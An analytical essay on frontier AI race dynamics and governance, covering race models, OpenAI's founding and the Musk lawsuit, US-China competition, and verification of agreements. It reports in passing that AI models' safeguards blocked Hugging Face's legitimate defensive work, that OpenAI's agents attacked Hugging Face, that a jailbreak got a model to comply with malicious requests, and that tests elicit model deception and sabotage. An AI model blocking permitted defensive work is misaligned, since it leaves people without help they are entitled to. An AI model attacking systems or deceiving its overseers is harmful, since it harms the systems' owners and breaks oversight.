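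Karnofsky takes both frames seriously but expects people to give competition too much weight. Helping good people beat bad people is more exciting than preventing an accident, and the work it calls for, such as building up an AI company, can be very profitable. People also tend to be overconfident about who the good people are. These are reasons to distrust enthusiasm for the competition frame, but they don't show that the frame is wrong. Whether it is wrong depends largely on how hard it is to make AI do what its developers intend. Karnofsky cites an informal survey of about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Some put the chance that such failures would drastically reduce the value of the future below 5 percent, and others put it above 95 percent.

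A simple example shows the trade-off between a better winner and a higher risk of disaster. Suppose a grant would raise a favoured developer's chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent, but the extra speed would raise the risk of disaster, whoever wins, from 20 to 23 percent. A safe win by the favoured developer is worth 100 and a disaster 0. If a safe win by the rival is worth 80, the grant lowers the expected value from 72 to about 71. If the rival's safe win is worth only 20, the grant raises the expected value from 48 to about 52. The grant leaves the expected value unchanged when the rival's safe win is worth about 67.

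On these numbers, the donor should give only if the rival's success would be at least a third worse than the favoured developer's, so a donor who exaggerates the rival's faults will give too readily. A difference that large is more plausible between a democracy and a dictatorship than between two companies that sell similar products in the same country.

### How good practice could spread

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei made the best case for founding a careful developer. He described a race to the top, in which a careful company shows that a responsible practice is possible and the market then pushes its competitors to adopt it. He distinguished this from hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

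Amodei's main example is hiring. Many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of a practice the company was known for, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was why. After a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. Anthropic also publishes safety techniques that others can use and risk analyses that help the public judge the whole industry.

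The mechanism is plausible because good researchers are scarce. A practice that costs $20 million a year is worth copying if it helps a company keep ten researchers who are each worth $5 million a year to it. But hardly any recruiting advantage could cover the cost of a year's pause. Cheap, visible practices are therefore likely to spread much more readily than expensive ones.

The evidence for the hiring effect is Amodei's own account, and a company may take an interest in a practice without adopting it. Mowshowitz likes the idea, but points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates may name a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false idea of what recruits care about.

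Safety frameworks are a better test because their dates are public. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI published a framework three months later, Google DeepMind after eight months and Meta after seventeen. Before publishing its framework, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, then its largest open-weight model, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Meta's seventeen-month delay is also more than five times as long as the best open-weight models currently trail the best closed ones.

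Meta may have published its framework because of a deadline rather than competition. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta published its own about a week before the Paris meeting. Anthropic had influenced governments by showing them what they could ask for, but the slowest companies may have needed a deadline to publish theirs.

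The companies copied the basic design, in which tests for dangerous abilities determine which safeguards a model needs. They also copied the exceptions. In 2025 OpenAI, like Anthropic before it, allowed itself weaker safeguards if a rival went ahead without them, and other developers retreated from their promises to pause. Imitation can therefore lower standards as well as raise them, and in this case it weakened the promise to pause, which was the most expensive commitment.

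The practice of admitting outside evaluators spread much faster. Altman matched Amodei's promise to admit them the next day, and the White House accord followed less than three weeks later. But according to Mowshowitz, OpenAI and Anthropic have since given evaluators less than employee-like access, partly to protect their trade secrets.

*AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (Rinehart, 2026) argues that competition has helped in another way, because developers in a hurry to release models build better tools for finding their faults quickly. One of these tools, Petri, uses an AI agent to hold realistic conversations with another model and try to draw out deception, sabotage or flattery. A separate model then scores the results. Scores for such misbehavior fell substantially during 2025 at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but not at xAI.

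These improvements could have come from customers' complaints as easily as from Anthropic's example. Rinehart was also writing in April 2026, three months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that by September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, believed no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Even if competition improves safety, safety can still lag too far behind the models' abilities.

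The drawback of this strategy, as Amodei admits, is that leading also speeds up the field. He adds in a footnote that a race to the top still works for a company that isn't in the lead, though less powerfully. The case for leading is therefore harder to make, because only the extra influence from being first can justify the extra speed. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic sets two examples, responsible practice and rushing towards superintelligence, and that others follow both. If the best practice anyone has is still inadequate, spreading it does little to make up for the extra speed.

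### OpenAI and the rivals it created

OpenAI is the clearest test of the idea that a new, better-intentioned developer can make the race safer. Its founders feared that Google would control advanced AI alone, and wanted to avoid an ordinary contest between companies. In November 2015, Greg Brockman hoped OpenAI would enter the field as "a neutral group" and turn the discussion towards humanity winning, according to the *OpenAI Email Archives*.

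OpenAI was competing with other AI developers before it was publicly announced. On December 11, 2015, the day it launched, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone who had agreed to join OpenAI, and proposed raising their pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk had already insisted on announcing $1 billion in funding because he thought $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. In January 2016, a correspondent whose name is redacted in the court record warned Musk that openly sharing AI might increase the danger.

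The need for money soon changed the plan. In July 2017 Sutskever wrote that OpenAI would need large amounts of capital, and that if it got the money it had a real chance to set the conditions under which AGI was born. A day later Brockman reported that Musk thought a non-profit had been right early on but might not be any longer. Brockman added that he and Sutskever agreed. When the talks over control broke down that September, Brockman and Sutskever admitted that they hadn't pressed Musk on control because the prospect of financial gain had influenced them.

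Musk misjudged which AI developer would matter, even though he was a founder of OpenAI with inside knowledge. In early 2018 he proposed taking control of OpenAI, through a majority stake or by merging it into Tesla, and the other founders refused, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). He left the board that year. In a December 2018 email listed in The Tech Emails Files, he wrote that humanity's future was "in the hands of Demis". He thought Google had won, but within five years OpenAI had released ChatGPT and Google was hurrying to catch up.

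OpenAI's founders had distrusted Google, and distrust of OpenAI then led others to start their own companies. According to Lawfare, Amodei left OpenAI because he feared that it did not take the dangers of AI seriously enough. He co-founded Anthropic in 2021. Musk founded xAI in 2023, and Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence. Anyone who distrusts the newest developer can use the same argument to start another, so the argument can justify new companies indefinitely.

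Whether OpenAI's founding was a mistake depends on whether competition or caution matters more. The founders partly succeeded in promoting competition, since Google did not get a monopoly and three companies have since held the lead in capability. But they also turned a field with one clear leader into a close race, which counts against them if the priority is caution. One reader of the published emails thought they had dramatically intensified a race in which DeepMind had no real competitor. Google might have moved more slowly alone, although another company could have challenged it a few years later. OpenAI also trained many of the people who now work on safety elsewhere.

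Another reader of the emails noticed that the founders seem to have barely considered joining someone else's project to improve it. Ambitious people who want to do the most important work themselves can easily find reasons why nobody else is fit to do it.

Musk, who had given OpenAI about $38 million, asked a court to hold it to its original purpose. He accused Altman and Brockman of "stealing a charity" by building a business on it. He wanted $150 billion in damages and Altman's removal, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. On May 18, 2026, a nine-person advisory jury unanimously found that he had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed the claims.

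Under the verdict form, the jurors had to stop once they found the claims too late, so they never decided whether OpenAI had broken its promise, as Mondaq's Chinese-language *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* explains. Musk said he would appeal but had not filed when the article appeared, around October. His antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft are still open, as are OpenAI's counterclaims, and the judge has appointed a mediator for the whole dispute. She doubts the antitrust claims because of the "fierce competition" in AI, which Musk had helped to start.

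OpenAI kept part of its non-profit structure. In 2025 it agreed that the OpenAI Foundation would control the business, and the foundation's stake was then worth $130 billion, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026). The foundation is now one of the richest charities in the world, and its wealth depends on the success of the company it is supposed to restrain.

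### What a third team costs

The 2013 race model gives a rough estimate of how much founding another developer raises the risk of disaster. When μ is 1, enmity is 1 and every team knows everyone's capability, the chance of disaster is 67 percent with two teams and 75 percent with three. To bring the risk back to 67 percent with three teams, enmity would have to fall to about 0.75 for all of them. Each team would then regard a rival's safe success as a quarter as good as its own, instead of worthless.

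This is a moderate change, and a newcomer that builds trust might achieve it. But the history of OpenAI, whose co-founders Musk and Altman are still suing each other, suggests that founding a company out of distrust is more likely to increase hostility.

The model leaves out several things in the newcomer's favour. In it, a careful team can't replace a reckless one, and teams can't invent and share safety techniques or persuade a government to regulate. It also assumes that the newcomer takes no staff from existing teams, whereas Anthropic's founders weakened OpenAI by leaving.

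A race to the top is fairly easy to add. Suppose the newcomer's example leads all three teams to keep at least a safety level f, whatever their rivals do. With enmity still at 1, the chance of disaster becomes

3/4 − f + f⁴/4.

A floor of about 0.08 is enough to cancel the effect of the third team, and a floor of 0.2 would lower the risk to 55 percent. In this model, then, a newcomer can offset the risk it adds by improving everyone's practices slightly. But every team that could overtake the leader has to observe the floor. If the team just behind ignores it, the leader must again worry about being overtaken. OpenAI's quick imitation therefore doesn't make up for Meta's seventeen-month delay and xAI's failing grade for safety.

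The model also leaves out one reason not to back the newcomer, which is timing. More competitors may bring advanced AI sooner, as they do in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, and leave everyone else less time to prepare.

Supporting an existing developer can help or harm depending on its place in the race. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.2, the modelled chance of disaster is 80 percent. Money that lengthens the lead to 0.3 lowers that chance to 70 percent, while the same help to the second team cuts the lead to 0.1 and raises the chance to 90 percent. This would favour backing the leader even if the challenger had somewhat better values. But the leader may change within weeks, so money given to today's leader may end up helping a follower. A long lead is also dangerous if a bad actor holds it.

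Change from within avoids this problem, because employees don't have to build another frontier model to be heard. In July 2026 employees of AI companies published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked governments to slow AI development. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared an uncontrolled acceleration of AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). About six weeks later Amodei published an essay with nearly the same title and a similar demand. It's unclear how much the petition influenced him or Altman, who was already talking about pacing development in July.

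Working from within a company has limits too. Amodei held a senior research position at OpenAI and still concluded that he had to leave. An employee who stays contributes to the company's progress and may become less willing to object as their shares become more valuable.

### Keeping a democracy ahead

In its *2028* paper, Anthropic applies the same reasoning to countries. In one scenario, the United States has a lead of 12 to 24 months, so China could not match its 2028 models until 2029 or 2030. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind and China uses them more widely. Anthropic's strongest argument is that AI could let authoritarian rulers carry out repression without relying on people to do it.

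The company also worries about who gets a dangerous ability first. If a Chinese laboratory had built Mythos Preview before an American one, the Chinese government would have been the first to have a system that can find and combine software vulnerabilities on its own. Chinese developers publish less about safety, and only 3 of 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluation by 2025. In a test by a US government centre, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests that used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for American models.

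Anthropic also argues that a close race would discourage safety measures in both countries, and that China will bargain more seriously when the United States is far ahead. The race model supports the first point, since a longer lead leaves room for caution. But even if the best Chinese model were two years behind, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would still be weeks apart and would still fear one another. The national lead would allow more time for safety only if the US government made all of them use it that way.

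So far Washington has shown little interest in slowing down. In September 2026 Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, said that a moratorium would cause the United States to lose its edge over China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress propose extending the American lead to buy time and bargaining power, while developing ways to verify agreements between countries that distrust each other. If automated AI research passed a danger threshold, they would push companies to move resources from the riskiest research to safety and to spreading existing AI. They are unsure whether slowing down would do more good than harm.

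The security dilemma is the main objection to this strategy. Chinese officials who learn that the United States is trying to keep them two years behind have a reason to speed up, hide their work and steal what they can. Anthropic says it wants peaceful relations and safety talks with China, but it also asks for measures to reduce China's computing capacity.

Critics add that an autocratic government can oppress its own people without threatening anyone abroad. Chinese people would suffer most from automated repression in China, and an American lead would not by itself protect them. The critics have a good point about motives, but outsiders also have reason to care about repression, and Anthropic cites threats beyond China's borders, such as the hacking of foreign companies and infrastructure.

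Chinese commentators see the whole debate as an attempt to preserve American dominance. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a *Global Times* article, quotes the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua's prediction that no company would really slow down because each wanted the others to do it. OpenAI paused four days after the article, and Anthropic delayed its next model in November, so Ma was wrong about short delays. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade academy, thought Americans assume that other countries will do to them what they would do to others. This resembles enmity in the race model. If each government expects the winner to push the loser down, both will take greater risks to win.

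Keeping a lead also requires protecting models from theft. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* says it is entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing model weights from American companies, and that this gives it more extensive access to frontier models than the US government has. If a thief can copy each new model one month after the developer finishes it, the thief stays one month behind however fast the developer works. Faster research would then advance both countries without lengthening the lead. Better security would lengthen the lead without speeding up research, so people in both frames can support it.

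The argument for a democratic lead also depends on the lead staying in democratic hands. Karnofsky could not name a government he felt great about trusting not to use AI to entrench one group's power. AI could free an American president from depending on soldiers and officials, just as it could free a Chinese leader. Anthropic argues in its paper that the United States should have the best AI, but it refused to let the Department of War use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans.

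Even without a coup, a democracy can use its lead in ways most of its citizens oppose. According to 80,000 Hours, four in five Americans, and almost as large a share of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development. President Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Voters can replace a president, which is an advantage over China's system, but an election may come after the decisive choices have been made.

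### How to judge whether an actor deserves backing

Every AI company says it cares about safety, so outsiders have to look for behavior that a less careful company would find hard to copy. A sacrifice is evidence of care only if a worse actor would have been less likely to make it. Suppose that, in a given situation, a careful company would delay its next model 60 percent of the time, and a company that only wants to look careful would do so 30 percent of the time. An outsider who initially thought the company was equally likely to be either kind should be two-thirds confident that it is careful after seeing it delay. If a chip shortage would have made both kinds equally likely to delay, the delay is not evidence either way.

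Anthropic's latest delay does fairly well by this standard. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei said that no security or safety incident had prompted the delay, and that it would continue past January if the company was not satisfied with its progress. At six weeks, the delay is also nearly half as long as the current gap between the best closed and the best open-weight models. Anthropic has stopped general releases of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse. It also waits 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier in research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days of everyone, so Anthropic does much less alone than it thinks necessary.

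Governance binds leaders only if it still works after they change their minds. In 2015 Altman planned bylaws under which OpenAI could not release technology that might endanger humanity without its board's consent. Eight years later the board used its strongest power and dismissed Altman, but it could not keep him out. In 2017 Musk promised that his initial control of the proposed company would soon be diluted. Sutskever and Brockman answered that he might keep it "despite current intent to the contrary". Outsiders can ask whether any founder might also keep control, then check who could remove that person and whether the staff, investors and suppliers would accept the removal.

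Backers should also ask who can enforce the company's promises. Musk's case against OpenAI ended without a ruling on its charitable purpose because he had waited too long to sue. A promise to benefit humanity is worth more if a regulator, or someone else with a clear right to sue, is always watching. Anthropic could drop its promise to pause without asking anyone outside the company.

Outside verification helps most when evaluators can see things the company would rather hide. Mowshowitz values Anthropic's and OpenAI's risk reports because they often contain embarrassing admissions, which a company mainly interested in its image would leave out. But he notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy a California law while keeping another for its real decisions. He doubts that a law requiring risk reports would stop a company like xAI or Meta from gaming it.

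An actor's behavior under pressure is the hardest sign to fake, because the actor can't choose when the pressure comes. Axios reported that Altman, a leading supporter of rapid AI development, called the Hugging Face attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training. Yet when the Pentagon dropped Anthropic over its two restrictions, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. An outsider might reasonably trust OpenAI more to respond to an accident than to refuse a powerful customer.

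The same test applies to states. American officials punished Anthropic when it criticised them in public, and the courts have so far undone only part of the punishment.

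## What actors outside the lead can still change

Most governments, companies and people will never decide when to train or release a frontier model. When a few actors race, everyone else has less time to prepare and less say over the terms on which they get AI. In June 2026, for example, customers worldwide lost access to Fable 5 for more than two weeks because of a dispute between one company and one government.

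The leaders still need machines, electricity, staff, customers and legal permission, and other people supply most of these. Those people can occasionally block a leader's plans. More often, they can delay them, make them more expensive or attach conditions.

### Middle powers

A middle power is a country with real economic or diplomatic weight that does not build frontier AI on the scale of the United States or China. *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (Leicht, 2025) argues that what these countries can do depends on how the two great powers treat AI. If both treat it as a weapon and share it only with trusted partners, a middle power has to side with one of them. If both sell it as a commodity, like oil, a middle power can deal with both and mainly needs something to sell in return. Middle powers are in the hardest position if the United States restricts access to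 the best models while China offers cheaper ones freely, because a country that takes the cheaper models may later find that it needed the better ones.

| Choice | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Join one side | Something the patron cannot easily replace, and good enough security to prevent leaks | The patron cuts off access anyway |
| Stay neutral | Sellers on both sides and the income to pay them | One side demands exclusive loyalty |
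| Pool resources | Enough chips, money and staff, and agreement on who controls them | The joint model comes too late |
| Bargain together | Members who refuse separate deals | A leader buys off some of them |

Bargaining together can work even when no member has much leverage alone. Suppose a safety rule would cost a developer 10 percent of its profits, and each of four countries accounts for 4 percent of those profits. The developer would rather leave any one country than comply, but leaving all four would cost it 16 percent. If two accept separate deals, the remaining two account for only 8 percent, which is too little to make the developer comply.

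Leicht writes that middle powers control none of the compute, model weights or AI systems they need. This is true of finished models, but the Netherlands has ASML and Taiwan has TSMC, and advanced chip production depends on both companies. But using such a position can provoke retaliation. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips, because it feared the company would move its know-how abroad. China stopped exports of Nexperia's chips, carmakers ran short, and the Dutch suspended their order in November.

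China has also formed its own group, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which it launched in July 2026 with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the UN Security Council in September that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Members may get cheaper AI, but because China is one of the two leaders, joining its group is closer to taking a side than to bargaining with both.

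### The European Union

The European Union can set conditions for selling AI to 450 million people. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. In 2025 the European Commission offered companies a code of practice as a simple way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

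Europe can also make carelessness expensive. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that strict product liability rules take effect there on December 9, 2026. Under strict liability, injured people must show that a defective product harmed them, but not that its maker was negligent. David Sacks prefers this kind of discipline to having regulators approve models in advance.

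If a release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 billion of damage, full liability adds $10 million to its expected cost, enough to pay for a good deal of testing. Liability is much less effective against the worst disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it owns and nobody could sue if everyone died. Both European laws also mainly concern what companies put on the European market, so a developer could do dangerous research with a model it never sells there.

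### American states, Congress and the courts

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the proposed ban on state regulation of AI, despite the lobbyists' warnings about China. That September, California adopted a law that makes the largest developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about ten minutes of OpenAI's compute spending in 2026. The duty to publish probably matters more than the fine, because it gives journalists, investors and other governments something to check.

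Congress could do far more than any state. In September 2026 John Thune, the Republican leader of the Senate, was working with Democrats on a bill to address the most catastrophic AI risks, such as biological weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026). The president would probably veto any such bill.

Courts can act without the support of a majority of voters, but only when somebody with a right to sue brings a case. In 2025 a federal judge in California held that Anthropic could train models on books it had bought, but not keep a library of pirated ones. The company agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion. That was less than 2 percent of what it raised from investors the following year, so the case penalized Anthropic without slowing it much. Judge Lin went further in March 2026 and temporarily blocked the government's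 measures against Anthropic. Litigation can also work against caution, as the subscribers' antitrust suit over the proposed slowdown shows.

### Employees

On July 28, 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and the number of signatories later reached 1,386. The signatories warned that leading companies could be close to automating AI research, and that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" to set the pace of AI development deliberately.

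The AI staff who appealed to the US wanted the option of slowing down to exist later, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, as Stan (2026) explained in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. This helped attract people who disagreed about almost everything else. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing might do more harm than good but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

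The signatories included Amodei, Sutskever and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI laboratory. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a first-day count, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, in which about 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, along with 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

These shares are far below the nine in ten OpenAI employees who threatened to leave in 2023, and the 2026 signatories made no threats. Their statement was evidence of what well-informed people feared, which may influence a government, but it didn't make anything harder for their employers. Truthout's *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (2026) criticised them for not addressing who should own AI or whether the public may refuse it. It also warned that government-backed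 pacing could make the few frontier companies indispensable in writing the rules meant to restrain them.

One resignation may have had a quicker effect. In September Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher, left Anthropic and wrote that neither it nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly", according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing*. The Los Angeles Times reports that his warning went viral and prompted Amodei's call for a slowdown. Amodei gave other reasons, so Coxon may have affected the timing of the call more than its content.

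In September, the administration gave its clearest answer to the wider calls for a slowdown. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said that companies worried about their own technology could stop and did not need anyone to force them, according to ifeng's *白宫反问AI公司* (2026). Vice President Vance said that companies begging for regulation felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse". Neither man addressed the signatories' main point, that a company which stops alone may only let its rivals overtake it.

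### Customers, investors and the public

Customers can leave a developer whose prices or terms they dislike. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports data from the measurement company Larridin that suggest several Chinese models can handle about 75 percent of the engineering tasks it tracks at a fifth of the cost of American ones. Being able to switch limits what the leaders can charge, but it also means that developers can lose customers by being cautious. When Hugging Face tried to use closed American models to defend itself against OpenAI's agents, the models' safeguards blocked the work. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the Security Council that his staff used an open Chinese model instead.

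Customers do more to promote AI safety when the danger falls on them. A business that gives an AI agent access to its accounts has a strong reason to refuse one that exceeds its instructions, but much less reason to refuse a reliable agent whose successor might endanger everyone.

Investors can withhold money or attach conditions to it. Those who bought Anthropic's shares in November 2026 instead made it easier for the company to defy the Pentagon, though their money will also pay for faster development.

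In a Pew Research Center survey published in August 2026, more than half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, according to ifeng, and job losses were among their main worries. But surveys rarely measure how much people would give up to get what they want, and a voter who dislikes AI may care more about petrol prices.

People have the most influence when a company wants to build something near them. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a huge data centre called Project Blue, largely because of the water and electricity it would use. Residents' opposition delayed the project and led to a design that needed much less water, but the developer still pursued it outside the city limits.

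WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) reports that opposition to data centres was also an issue among voters of both parties in the November 2026 midterms. Trump responded by urging communities to make developers pay but not to shut them out. He also announced penalties for companies that build data centres abroad. If he enforces them, developers will lose their easiest response to local resistance, which is to build abroad, and American towns will be able to ask for more.

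### Changing the leader or changing the rules

An outsider with limited time can try to influence who leads or try to change the rules for any leader. Suppose a better head of one company would cut the risk of disaster by 6 percentage points if that company led at the decisive moment, and the company has a one in three chance of leading then. Having the better head would cut the risk by 2 points on average. A rule that would cut the risk by 3 points, whoever leads, would reduce it more on average if the rule had a better than two-thirds chance of still being in force at that moment.

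Another advantage of rules is that outsiders don't have to judge anyone's character. Rules also protect a careful company from less careful rivals, if someone enforces them.

The two strategies overlap in enforcement, because leaders can weaken the bodies that check them. The US government tests AI through the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, an independent division of the Commerce Department. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials there had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. An evaluator who answers to the president may find it hard to publish results the president dislikes.

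The companies that signed the White House Accord have at least accepted deadlines. They are to hire an outside auditor by the end of December and have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to a White House statement quoted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). But these are internal standards, and a company that can rewrite its own standards can lower them when a rival comes close. Outsiders therefore still have reason to care who leads, and especially whether the leader will accept rules that a successor could not easily remove.

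### One project or several

A government could also merge the leading companies' efforts into one national project. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined this idea in *Should there be just one Western AGI project?* (2024), focusing on how a merger would affect racing, security and the concentration of power.

The case for merging is that American companies would no longer have to fear one another. In the 2013 race model, with three American teams and one Chinese team, an enmity of 1, a μ of 1 and full information, the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If the American teams merge into one that is as capable as the best of them, it falls to 65 percent, because the average gap between the top two teams rises from 0.2 to 0.35. One project might also be easier to guard and supervise than several.

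Most of the danger in the model remains because China is still racing. Hadshar and Davidson point out that the model leaves out how China might react to a national project, which it could see as a threat and a reason to speed up. A single project would also be a more tempting target for spies, so they are unsure whether security would improve overall.

Hadshar and Davidson think that, on balance, merging AI companies into a single project would probably be a mistake, mainly because it would concentrate power. Competing companies sell access to their models, watch one another and give officials an alternative if one of them behaves badly. A single project would remove these checks and give a few people control over the most capable AI, probably with the power of the state behind them.

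Several projects also mean several leaders who might try to seize power, so adding projects does not always lower the risk of a takeover. If each leader has a 5 percent chance of trying, a single project with nobody to resist it carries a 5 percent risk. With three projects, the risk is about 3 percent if rivals would defeat four in five attempts. Three projects carry less risk than one only if rivals would defeat more than two-thirds of attempts. Someone who expects the companies to be weak checks on one another, or who fears accidents much more than tyranny, has a stronger reason to favour a merger.

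### What the United States and China would have to verify

At the Security Council in September 2026, Amodei proposed starting with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then building ways for governments to check that others keep their promises. Kumari reports that he thinks an agreement needs either strong verification or a scope so narrow that cheating would not give a country an overwhelming military advantage. In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), Sacks wrote that China is very unlikely to join a global agreement.

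| Promise | What the other side would have to see | What undetected cheating could cause |
|---|---|---|
| Report serious incidents | Incidents that the government has kept secret | A late warning |
| Keep people in charge of major military operations | How military software works in use | An attack that nobody approved |
| Test models before release | The tests, their results and the models | A dangerous model in wide use |
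| Limit the speed of AI research | Every large stock of chips and what it is doing | A lead that could become decisive |

To verify a limit on speed, inspectors would first have to find the chips. Large data centres are hard to hide because they need so much electricity, but smaller ones are not. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of the chips smuggled into China through 2025 differ by more compute than Anthropic was using at the end of that year.

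Inspectors would then have to learn what the chips are doing without learning the company's secrets. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips regularly store a digital fingerprint of the model they are training. The company would later show inspectors a record of its training, and the inspectors would rerun parts of it to see whether the results matched the fingerprints. They could check a random sample of chips. If a company misused 2 percent of its chips, a sample of 150 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one misused chip. The sample would come only from chips the company had declared, so it could not reveal a secret data centre.

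The faster AI advances, the sooner inspectors must catch cheating. Suppose an agreement halves the present speed of research and one side secretly continues at full speed. After six months, the cheater has gained a lead of three months of progress at the present speed, which is about how far the best open-weight model now lags. If automated research could later run at four times the present speed, and the agreement held it to the present speed, six months of cheating would gain eighteen months of progress. An agreement that is easy enough to verify today could therefore become too dangerous to trust.

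The two governments' agreements so far require much less verification. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. At the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that month, the governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Arab News' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). The governments did not say which incidents would justify using the AI channel or what information they would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

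Trump showed little interest in going further. "Why would I want to do anything?" he asked a few days later, reasoning that the United States was ahead, according to The Korea Times' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that by November 10 Bessent expected the dialogue to include exchanges on how to test advanced models before release. Such exchanges would meet a small part of what the employees had asked for in July, but they would not control the pace of development.

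The presidents met again in Shenzhen alongside a summit on November 18 and 19. Trump warned there that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Afterwards, Bessent said they had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. Trump announced on November 20 that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but he did not say what they would cover or when talks would begin, according to WGCU.

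TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how it would monitor the military promise or what counts as a major operation. Inspectors could not easily check compliance, because an officer who approves every AI recommendation within a second is still technically involved. The promise may hold even so, since neither president has much reason to want a machine to start a war without his approval.

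The US and China continued to compete over AI throughout. On November 16, two days before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent said the agreement would not affect the contest for AI supremacy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The two presidents expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, but they have not agreed to limit how fast either country develops AI.

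### Whether outsiders' influence will last

Most of this influence depends on leaders needing other people, and advanced AI could make them need people less. When nine in ten OpenAI employees threatened to leave in 2023, their departure would have stopped about nine-tenths of the company's work. The same walkout would have stopped 45 percent of the work if AI had been doing half of it, and 9 percent if AI had been doing nine-tenths. In the latter case, the board might have waited for the employees to calm down.

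Whole populations could also lose leverage. A government that gets most of its revenue from a few AI companies and fills its army with robots could more safely ignore strikes and protests. Elections could still take place, but voters would depend on officials, or on AI systems, to respect the results.

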